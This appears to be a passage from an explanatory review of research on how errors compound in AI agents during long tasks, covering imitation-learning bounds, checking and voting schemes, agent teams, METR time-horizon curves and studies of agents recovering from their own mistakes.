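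Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect outside arithmetic, in failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough because the researchers looked for notes about agents repeating their mistakes, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because it never understood the task. They acknowledge that deciding whether a step was correct often takes judgement on these tasks, which is why they built the artificial one. They also describe self-conditioning as a property of current models that further training might remove.

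### Drift in software agents

Lauffer and colleagues directly measured covariate shift in agents that fix software bugs. They compared an expert model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with two smaller student models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate its runs. They picked ten problems at random from SWE-smith, a collection of programming tasks, and generated 50 runs for each model.

At every turn, the researchers fed the whole history of the run into a separate model that turns text into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories get similar lists. They then calculated how far the students' histories were from the expert's using the Fréchet distance, which compares the average position and the spread of two groups. The distance dipped slightly until around turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising steadily. A second measure of distance gave a similar curve. The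 distance between different runs by the same expert stayed very low, so the growth isn't just a result of longer transcripts.

Covariate shift predicts this pattern, which appeared in students trained on the expert's own runs. But a student can move away from the expert without making mistakes, for example by fixing a bug in a different way or explaining itself at greater length. Lauffer and colleagues didn't measure how often the students made a mistake at each turn, so their curves can't show how much of the drift was harmful. Ten problems is also a small sample.

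One of the researchers' recorded runs shows what harmful drift can look like. A student model had to fix a fault in YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files. It spent 29 turns without finding the fault, mostly rereading the same few files from the top in chunks of about 50 lines. As part of a training method they were testing, the researchers then let Claude 3.7 Sonnet take over, without telling it that another model had made the earlier moves. Claude read two more chunks, identified the fault and fixed it.

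## The case that errors can be caught or unlearned before they spread

The student wasted turns in the YamlLint run but could still complete the task. If most mistakes are like this, developers can stop errors from compounding by training an agent to recover from them, or by building a system around the agent that catches a mistake before later steps depend on it.

### The cost of one wrong action

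The bound by Ross and colleagues used u, the most steps that one mistake can cost if an expert then takes over. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the same idea measured in lost reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it as

μ = the largest value of Q(x, a*) − Q(x, a)

over all situations x and actions a. Here a* is the expert's action in situation x, and Q(x, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a and leaving every later choice to the expert.

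Ordering too many crisps does modest harm by this measure, because an expert shopkeeper would stop ordering them until the surplus had sold. Deleting the only copy of a backup could make the whole task fail, because even the expert can't restore it. Since μ is a maximum, one ruinous action anywhere in the task makes it large, even if the agent would almost never take that action.

Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), that takes advantage of recoverability. The learner attempts the task, with the expert choosing some of the actions at first. For every situation the learner encounters, the expert records what it would have done. The learner then trains on these records together with all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats with the expert choosing fewer and fewer of the actions. This gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes,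 whereas Pomerleau had to create recovery examples artificially.

Let R be the highest total reward a run can earn, n the number of training runs, and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. Leaving out constants, the standard bounds on the learner's loss over H steps are:

imitating expert runs: R · H · ln|Π| / n

DAgger: μ · H · ln|Π| / n

If each step can earn one point, R equals H and the first bound grows with H², as Ross and Bagnell's did, while the second grows only with H, provided μ stays fixed. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, μ equals R and the second bound loses its advantage.

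### Imitation that doesn't get worse with length

Foster and colleagues argue that the first bound makes ordinary imitation look worse than it is. It applies to a learner that minimises the number of wrong choices. Developers of language models usually minimise the log loss instead, which is −ln of the probability the model gives to the expert's action, added up over the run. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

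loss ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound doesn't include the number of steps, H. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 expert runs and δ = 5%, the loss is at most 1.4% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000.

The proof works with whole runs. Minimising the log loss limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run, and this limit depends on the number of runs, not on their length. Until the first departure, the learner is in exactly the situations the expert would be in, so covariate shift can't have begun. After it, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the learner loses all of R. The guarantee therefore holds because departures are rare, whether or not the learner can recover from them.

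Ross and Bagnell's bound is quadratic because they kept the error rate per step fixed as the task grew longer. A learner that departs from the expert in 1% of runs has an error rate of about 0.01% per step on a 100-step task, and about 0.001% on a 1,000-step task. The rate can fall if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because a longer run then contains more examples of the same rule. If the policy needs a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to the task length H, and the quadratic bound returns. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their worst case for policies of that kind.

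Under this guarantee, the total loss can still grow in proportion to length if every step can earn a point, because R then grows with H. If the expert's choices are partly random, as a language model's usually are, the loss shrinks more slowly as training runs accumulate, but on a pass/fail task, where R is 1, the loss still doesn't grow with length.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training imitators on runs of different lengths. In a simulation of a walking figure and in the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator did no worse relative to the expert on longer runs. But in a third test, where the imitator had to close a series of open brackets in the correct order, its loss rose with length. The researchers attribute this to the expert's rule becoming more complex as sequences grew. In these experiments, the imitator had the same network design as the expert, so it could in principle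 copy the expert perfectly.

### When the student can't match the expert

A small model that learns from a much larger one probably can't copy it perfectly, and in this case length matters again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows this using the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how differently two policies distribute probability over whole runs and is zero for identical policies. If the best available policy is at distance ε² from the expert, training on the log loss can select one at a distance of roughly ε²H, where H is the number of steps. On a 1,000-step task, a distance of 0.0001 could become about 0.1, and more data wouldn't help.

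For example, suppose one policy matches the expert except in one run in 10,000, when it does badly at every step, and another is very slightly off at every step of every run. Log loss sums the penalties from each step, so training selects the second policy whenever its average penalty per step is lower. But on a long task, the second policy departs from the expert in far more runs than the first.

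Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can have this problem, with a distance that grows at least in proportion to H. Their example is extreme, because the best policy in it is only 2^(−H) away from the expert, a tiny gap when the task is long. A method that compares whole runs avoids the growth but takes too much computation to be practical. They also show that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely, even for a simplified type of language model.

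Corrections from an expert can help a learner that can't learn everything the expert does. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second move can repair any mistake in the first. A learner that sees only expert runs must learn the complicated pattern. With corrections through DAgger, it can get the first move wrong and learn the repair, which takes far fewer runs. This isn't a general solution, because the limit Rohatgi and colleagues found also applies to some methods that consult the expert during training.

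### Training language-model agents on corrections

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted DAgger to agents that fix software bugs. The students were two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised in coding. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was chosen at random to act, and the teacher was chosen less often as training went on. At every turn, including those where the student acted, the teacher also supplied the action it would have taken, and the student was trained to reproduce it.

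The table gives the share of bugs each student fixed on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's | 23.4% | 26.2% |
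| Student starts each run, teacher finishes it | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing of turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The two DAgger-style students beat the best competing method by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 of the 466 tasks. Two equally good models could easily differ by three points by chance on a test of this size, so neither result is strong alone, although both students improved. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair because that method used only 293 training tasks, while the others drew on 2,338.

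Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's token probabilities were from the teacher's during the student's own runs. When the student trained only on the teacher's runs, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger-style training, the gap stayed near 0.10. Covariate shift would explain the rise, since the student never trained on the situations it met in its own runs.

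Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler arrangement, in which the student starts a run and the expert takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns, as Claude did in the YamlLint run. They kept only the runs that passed the software's tests, and trained the student on the expert's part of each. After training on 2,000 of Claude's runs, their 32-billion-parameter student fixed 31.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Training it on another 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%. Training it instead on 2,000 expert runs and 961 corrected ones raised it to 40.0%.

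The student's score depended heavily on its training data. A run can pass its tests and still contain many steps that an agent shouldn't copy. When the researchers also trained the student on its own turns from the corrected runs, it scored only 31.8%, although all of those runs had succeeded. It scored 36.4% when they left in runs with long stretches of repetition, such as reading files 20 times in a row.

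In the same experiment, bug-fixing runs that the student started and Claude finished succeeded 62.3% of the time, on a set of training tasks chosen because language models were known to be able to solve them. The student working alone succeeded in 36% of its training attempts. Many of the student's poor starts could therefore be repaired, at least by a stronger model.

These results support training on corrections, but they don't settle the dispute about length because neither group compared short tasks with long ones. The gains could come from a lower error rate at every step rather than from slower compounding.

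### Checking and redoing steps

An agent can also correct errors during a run without further training, if something checks its work. The agent from earlier, which gets 1% of its steps wrong, completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If a checker catches 90% of the errors before the agent takes its next step, and the agent redoes every rejected step, the chance of success rises to about 90%.

This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. Suppose instead that it can never catch 30% of errors and catches 90% of the rest. The share that gets through is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so 0.37% of steps contain an uncaught error and the agent succeeds 69% of the time. The table also shows the effect of checking each step a second time.

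| Checking method | Steps with an uncaught error | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 1% | 37% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 0.1% | 90% |
| The same, with two independent checks | 0.01% | 99% |
| Blind to 30%, catches 90% of the rest | 0.37% | 69% |
| The same checker used twice | 0.307% | 74% |
| Two such checkers with unrelated blind spots | 0.137% | 87% |

Repeating the same check barely helps once most of the remaining errors are ones it always misses. Even with unlimited repetition, success never rises above 74%. Adding a second checker that misses different errors helps much more. An agent that reviews its own work is likely to miss the same kinds of errors it makes, because the misunderstanding that caused an error may also make the result look correct.

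False alarms do less damage. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, the agent makes about six extra attempts over the whole task, and its chance of success hardly changes. But redoing a step helps only if the second attempt can differ from the first, and an agent that has misread its instructions may produce the same wrong step every time.

Some errors show up only after several steps, as when a programmer tests a finished function. The agent then has to return to a saved state and redo everything since. Suppose a test catches every error but runs only at the end of a block of steps. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a block of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time, so a 1,000-step task with a save point every ten steps takes about 1,106 steps on average, including repeats. With a single test at the end of the task, the agent would need about 23,000 attempts on average,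 or 23 million steps. Frequent save points keep the number of steps from growing exponentially with the length of the task.

A saved state protects the agent only if it was correct when the agent saved it. If an early error passes the test, every later save contains it too. Restoring a saved state also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email to a supplier. Deleting the failed attempt from the transcript removes mistakes that the model might imitate, but it also removes the record of what didn't work.

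### Voting over a million small steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same small question several times and compared the answers, rather than using a separate checker. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and failed almost every time with more.

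MAKER makes fresh calls to a model for every move. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but nothing else from the run. The model returned its move and the position that would result. MAKER kept calling the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next step.

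If each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table applies this to a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead, k | Error rate per step after voting | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0 |
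| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 99% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | almost 100% | 99% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote reduces the error rate about a hundredfold, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on these moves was low enough that a lead of three votes sufficed, and MAKER completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

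The formula assumes that one wrong vote doesn't make another more likely, and Meyerson and colleagues found that this was only roughly true. A few moves were much harder for the model than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle. The error rate also rose to around 10% once an answer passed about 700 tokens. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and asked again. When the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than if errors had been independent.

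The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, so the model never has to plan. A short description of the disks contains everything that matters from earlier moves, so each call can start without the transcript and its errors. Each step has only one correct move under the given strategy, so MAKER can count votes by looking for exact matches. It settles each vote before making the move. The researchers acknowledge that a short computer program could also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out a plan reliably, and they leave open how many important tasks break down into such simple steps.

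Few of a shopkeeper's decisions are like this. If three calls return orders of 8, 9 and 10 boxes of crisps, no answer has a lead, and all three may be reasonable. If most calls make the same mistake about demand, voting makes the result worse. When voting continues until one answer leads by three, a model that is right 40% of the time on a question would get it right only 23% of the time. One such question would probably make a task that allows no errors fail.

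Shared errors may also explain why majority voting helped so little in the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues. The models voted after reading a transcript that contained their own mistakes, so the same mistakes could influence every vote. MAKER's calls didn't include such a transcript, so some of its success may come from starting fresh at each step, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

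### Errors in teams of agents

Developers also divide work among several agents, which gives errors another way to spread but lets one agent check another's work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound for a team of n agents that work on separate parts of a task. If each part is wrong with probability p, and one uncaught error spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times p. Five agents with a 10% error rate would fail 41% of the time. If a coordinating agent caught 80% of the errors and had them fixed, the team would fail about 10% of the time. The bound applies the pⁿ model to parallel work. A single agent that did all five parts with the same error rate would also fail 41% of the time, so the bound doesn't show that teams are more prone to error.

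Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They gave teams and single agents similar computing budgets. They report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in teams of independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The failure rate itself was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

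That average hides large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, single agents scored 34.9% and teams with a coordinator scored 63.1%. On PlanCraft, a set of tasks about making items in Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, twice as often as teams with a coordinator (28.2%). Independent teams succeeded only 17.0% of the time. Their agents couldn't correct one another because the final step joined their answers without comparing them.

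Judging from the logs, one reason is that a financial question often has parts that several agents can research at the same time, while making an item in PlanCraft can take just three actions in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job needed its own agent. Messages between the agents used up much of the budget that a single agent could devote to the task.

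## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls with task length

If every step of a task carries the same risk, the hazard rate should stay constant as the task goes on. If errors lead to more errors, it should rise, and if agents repair most of their mistakes as they learn how the task works, it could fall. The way success falls as tasks get longer helps decide between these views of compounding error, but less than one might hope.

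### A hazard rate that falls

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when machines break down, adds one adjustable number, k, to Ord's half-life model:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)ᵏ)

hazard rate at length t = kλ(λt)^(k−1)

The hazard is constant when k = 1, which gives the same curve as Ord's. It rises when k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1.

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's results. Ord reports that k was mostly around 0.6 for the AI models and about 0.37 for the human participants. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

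When k is 0.6, the hazard is proportional to t^(−0.4), so the risk of failure per minute at ten hours is about 40% of the risk at one hour. An agent that can do half of all one-day tasks would then complete 35% of two-day tasks, compared with 25% if the hazard were constant. People with the same success rate on one-day tasks and a k of 0.37 would complete 41% of two-day tasks.

Ord also notes that k hardly changed as models improved over the years. Nearly all the progress came from changes in λ, which lower the hazard by the same factor at every task length. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him. It had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which a lower k, closer to the human value, would have explained perfectly. But its fitted k was about the same as other models', while its λ was close to the human value. He suspects there is too little data to say much about any individual model.

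### What the curves predict for reliable agents

A falling hazard sounds like good news, but it makes high reliability harder to reach. For the Weibull curve, the time horizon at success rate s is

T(s) / T(50) = (ln(s) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a constant hazard gives it a 99% horizon of 0.0145 × 600 minutes, or about 9 minutes. With k = 0.6, the fraction 0.0145 is raised to the power 1.67, and the 99% horizon falls to about half a minute. It falls because both curves pass through 50% at 10 hours, so if less of the risk comes late, more of it has to come early. The result is very sensitive to k, and at k = 0.8 the 99% horizon would be 3 minutes.

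METR uses a different curve, the log-logistic, in which the odds of success shrink by a fixed factor each time the task doubles in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 in METR's original data, so each doubling multiplies the odds by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The table applies all three curves to the same agent.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
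|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 13 min | 9 min | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 31 seconds | 20% |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 2 h 1 min | 3 min | 23% |

At this slope, METR's curve implies a falling hazard, as Hamilton's analysis does. Their predictions for the 40-hour task are close, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of six. The gap is wider in the fits Ord discusses, where the Weibull 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic one. The log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that nobody knows which is right, so 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

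### The gap between 50% and 80% horizons

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon seems to be an easy test of whether the hazard is constant. The ratio should be 3.1 if the hazard is constant and 6.6 if the Weibull shape parameter k is 0.6. METR's average slope implies a ratio of about 5, which corresponds to a k of 0.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 and 15 minutes give a ratio of 3.9, or a k of about 0.8. These ratios suggest that the hazard falls, though less steeply than Ord's figure of 0.6 implies. Claude Opus 4.5's long 50% horizon and unremarkable 80% horizon suggest a steeper fall.

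But METR derives both horizons from a single logistic curve fitted to each agent's results, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The ratio between the horizons depends only on the curve's slope, so it can't show whether the logistic shape is right.

The evidence is also weakest for the newest agents. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that even its expanded set of tasks is nearly saturated, and that testing stronger agents will require longer tasks. If an agent completes most of the tasks in the set, its 50% horizon lies near or beyond the longest of them, and the slope depends on a handful of failures. METR also corrected an error in its modelling. The estimates depend somewhat on the choice of tasks too. When METR (2026) added more, it revised the horizons of many models, although most of the new figures stayed within the old confidence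 intervals.

### How a mixture of tasks can hide compounding

A more basic problem with inferring the mechanism from METR's curves is that they compare separate tasks of different lengths. Ord writes that hazard rates decline "as a task goes on", but the curves don't show when in a task an agent went wrong.

Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks carry a constant hazard of 0.1 an hour and the other half carry a constant hazard of 1.0. The easy half might be routine programming and the hard half might involve a tool the agent barely knows. Someone who pooled the results would see this:

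| Task length | Success rate | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 64% | 0.36 |
| 3 hours | 40% | 0.16 |
| 10 hours | 18% | 0.10 |

The pooled hazard falls from 0.55 to 0.16 within three hours, even though the hazard doesn't fall for either hard or easy tasks. The agent fails nearly all the hard tasks that last three hours, so the remaining successes come almost entirely from easy ones.

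Pooling the two kinds of task can even mask compounding errors. If the hazard of each kind rises every hour by a tenth of its starting value, it is 30% higher after three hours, yet the pooled hazard falls from 0.55 to 0.18 over the same period. Hamilton's result is therefore compatible with agents that get steadily worse during every task.

Conversely, the pooled hazard can rise without any compounding if the longest tasks in a collection are mostly of the hard kind. The low value of k for humans may partly reflect a mixture of strong and weak participants, an explanation Ord had already left open. The pooled curve still helps predict success on similar tasks, but to learn why success falls, researchers need to vary the length of the work while keeping as much else as possible the same.

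### One document, edited many times

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, came closest to doing this. The three Microsoft researchers built DELEGATE-52, a set of 310 work environments from 52 fields such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document and five to ten possible edits, each with an inverse. In the accounting example, a model first splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so the researchers could measure damage without writing reference answers. Their scoring program for each field ignores harmless differences (200 g of butter written as 0.2 kg) and penalises real ones (200 g changed to 800 g).

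Nineteen models each made ten such round trips per document. Every edit took place in a fresh session, so the model never saw a transcript of its earlier work, and mistakes could carry forward only through the document. The fresh sessions rule out the kind of self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in transcripts. They also make recovery very difficult, because the model has no copy of the original to check a damaged ledger against.

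If a model lost the same fraction of the document's score on every round trip, the score after ten round trips would be the score after the first raised to the tenth power. The predictions in this table use that formula.

| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Predicted after 10 | Actual after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
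| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

All five models did better than predicted. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a model's error rate on short work evidently doesn't determine how it will do on long work.

Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the total damage came from critical failures, which they defined as round trips in which the score dropped by at least 10%. They also report how many runs had suffered at least one critical failure by various points. We can use these figures to calculate a hazard rate, which is the chance of a first critical failure on each round trip among runs that have not yet had one.

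| Round trips | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| 2–3 | 5.4% | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| 4–5 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| 6–7 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 8–10 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

Here the hazard falls along a sequence of edits to the same document, which is much closer to what "as a task goes on" means. But recovery probably doesn't explain the fall, since the models had almost no means of recovering. The documents differ in difficulty (17 of the 19 models handled Python files almost without loss), so the runs that survive to the eighth round trip disproportionately involve easier documents. Most environments also had fewer than ten edits, so the later round trips repeated edits that the surviving runs had already completed. Both effects would lower the hazard even if damage to a document made further damage more likely. Researchers could test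 whether it does by planting errors in the document, much as Sinha and colleagues planted them in the transcript.

When the researchers extended the experiment to 50 round trips, GPT-5.4 kept losing points, but more slowly. It lost 27 points over the first ten round trips and another 14 over the next forty.

Laban and colleagues found that each extra thousand tokens of document length lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The loss grew about fivefold over ten times as many round trips, which is slower than if each one had added the same amount. These figures don't support their description of the effect as snowballing, but their broader warning that short tests understate the harm is still right.

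Most of these results come from models that rewrote the files directly. When the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, all four did worse, by an average of 6 points after ten round trips. The tools were basic, and a better-designed agent might have benefited from them.

### Separate tasks of different lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion about long tasks. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Each field had the same number of tasks in each group, and every model attempted every task three times with the same tools. The average success rate was 76% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes), 60% on medium ones (5 to 30 minutes), 51% on long ones (30 minutes to 2 hours) and 52% on very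 long ones (over 2 hours).

The researchers conclude that success falls faster with task length than the pⁿ model predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Treating a long task as about four times the length of a short one, they predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the actual rate was 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, they predict a 29% success rate on medium tasks, at twice the length of short ones, but the actual rate was 12.1%.

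The same calculation for the other models gives a different impression:

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted on long tasks | Actual on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12.1% |

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts, although for some the difference is well within the margin of error. On medium tasks, six of the ten did worse. The long-task result also depends on the assumption that a long task is four times as long as a short one. Measured in human time, it is at least six times as long, and with a factor of six all ten models did better than predicted. So the data do not support the general claim that success falls faster than pⁿ.

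The kind of task also changes with length, which is a better reason for caution. A short software task might be to fix one function, while a very long one might be to convert a program from Python 2 to Python 3. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time may need 15 to 25. This difference probably helps explain why the average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software between the short and the very long tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Every run also had a budget of 120,000 input tokens, which a long task is more likely to exhaust.

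Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to positively correlated errors: an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. As evidence, they cite runs that ended before the agent completed the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, these rose from 1% of short tasks to 25% of very long ones. But an agent that fails at the first part has had little time to accumulate errors, so the increase fits better with long tasks being harder from the start. Correlation also doesn't easily explain success rates below pⁿ, because clustered errors usually raise the success rate.

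The study does report one sign of trouble that develops during a run, a sudden jump in how erratically an agent switches between tools, which the researchers call a meltdown. Meltdowns occurred in 4% of DeepSeek V3's short runs and 19% of its very long ones, typically around the 17th step in the very long runs. But a longer run gives the detector more chances to register a meltdown, and switching between many tools can be a sensible way to do a big job. DeepSeek V3 still completed about 80% of the very long tasks.

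### Short tasks built up into long ones

Wang and colleagues built long tasks from short ones, which avoids some of these problems. For operating-system and database work, they inserted extra steps that the agent could not skip, such as permission checks. For websites and robot arms, they joined several independent tasks into one. They then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. In all four settings, the success rate held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very little lengthening in web tasks, and later in operating-system and database tasks.

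A rising hazard would produce a plateau in success rates followed by a sharp drop, whereas a constant hazard produces its largest losses at the start. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew. Even if every extension had doubled the length, a constant hazard would have given 86%, 74% and 54%. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96% to 26% at the first extension.

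These robot results provide little evidence about compounding, however. The agent received the positions of three coloured cubes and wrote a complete plan for two robot arms, which a simulator then carried out. It never saw the result of one action before choosing the next, so its mistakes could not lead it into unfamiliar situations, and it had no chance to correct them. The experiment measures how much harder it is to write a longer plan correctly in one go. The results were also noisy. At one length, GPT-5-mini's success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across three runs.

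In the other settings the agent did respond to what it saw, but joining tasks adds work, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent has to keep track of several goals. The starting point was also unusually favourable, since they picked web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run.

A limit on the number of steps may also have sharpened the drop. In one web run, the agent needed the total of a customer's latest cancelled order. It opened the orders page but left for the video games section without checking, and did the same again at step 10. At step 32 it read the total, $365.42, but said it would report it after visiting the video games section. It never did, and the run ended at the 60-step limit. The repeated mistake does show an error persisting. But with a fixed limit, success will also collapse once tasks need close to 60 steps, even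 if the agent is no more likely to make a mistake at step 50 than at step 5.

### Following errors inside a run

None of these comparisons records whether the agent was right or wrong at each moment. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, tried to record this by comparing, at every step, what the agent's actions and messages implied about the state of the task with the true state. In simulated customer-service work for a shop, errors came in longer bursts than independent errors would.

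This is evidence against the simplest version of the pⁿ model, but it doesn't show that one mistake causes new ones. An agent that wrongly believes it has refunded an order will be wrong at every step until it finds out, so a single mistake will appear as a long burst of errors. Song and Cai found that a model in which each step depends only on the previous one explained part of the pattern. In household tasks described in text, agents did not seem to get firmly stuck in false beliefs.

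In tests of general assistants, agents could keep taking valid actions after their understanding of the task had become wrong. The gap between the validity of their actions and the accuracy of their understanding was largest when they drew an intermediate conclusion.

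## Whether agents notice and undo their own mistakes

Song and Cai found that agents can keep taking valid actions after misunderstanding a task, so finding where a run went wrong requires reading it step by step. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues had annotators look for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 were tasks in a command-line terminal, which the researchers call computer use, 565 were software bugs and 102 were analyses of biological data. Most of the runs came from existing collections and used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps.

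A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision rather than an observation of the environment, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. The third condition can't be meant literally, because it would make recovery impossible, and many agents recovered. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two people was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

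Rahman and colleagues say an agent recovered if it made a mistake and solved the task anyway. Their counts give this breakdown:

| | Annotators marked a mistake | Annotators marked no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solved the task | 343 runs | 804 runs |
| Agent failed the task | 783 runs | 588 runs |

Agents therefore recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. The table also shows that 588 of the 1,371 failures, or 43%, had no single turning point. The researchers describe these failures as building up gradually through several weak decisions, but the labels can't confirm this because the annotators marked every step in these runs as correct. The annotators may instead have missed a mistake, or the agent may have made reasonable choices and run out of steps.

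### Recovery with and without noticing

Agents recovered in 72% of software runs with a mistake, but in only 19% of terminal runs with one. The overall recovery rate is close to the terminal rate because terminal tasks made up about three-quarters of the runs with a mistake.

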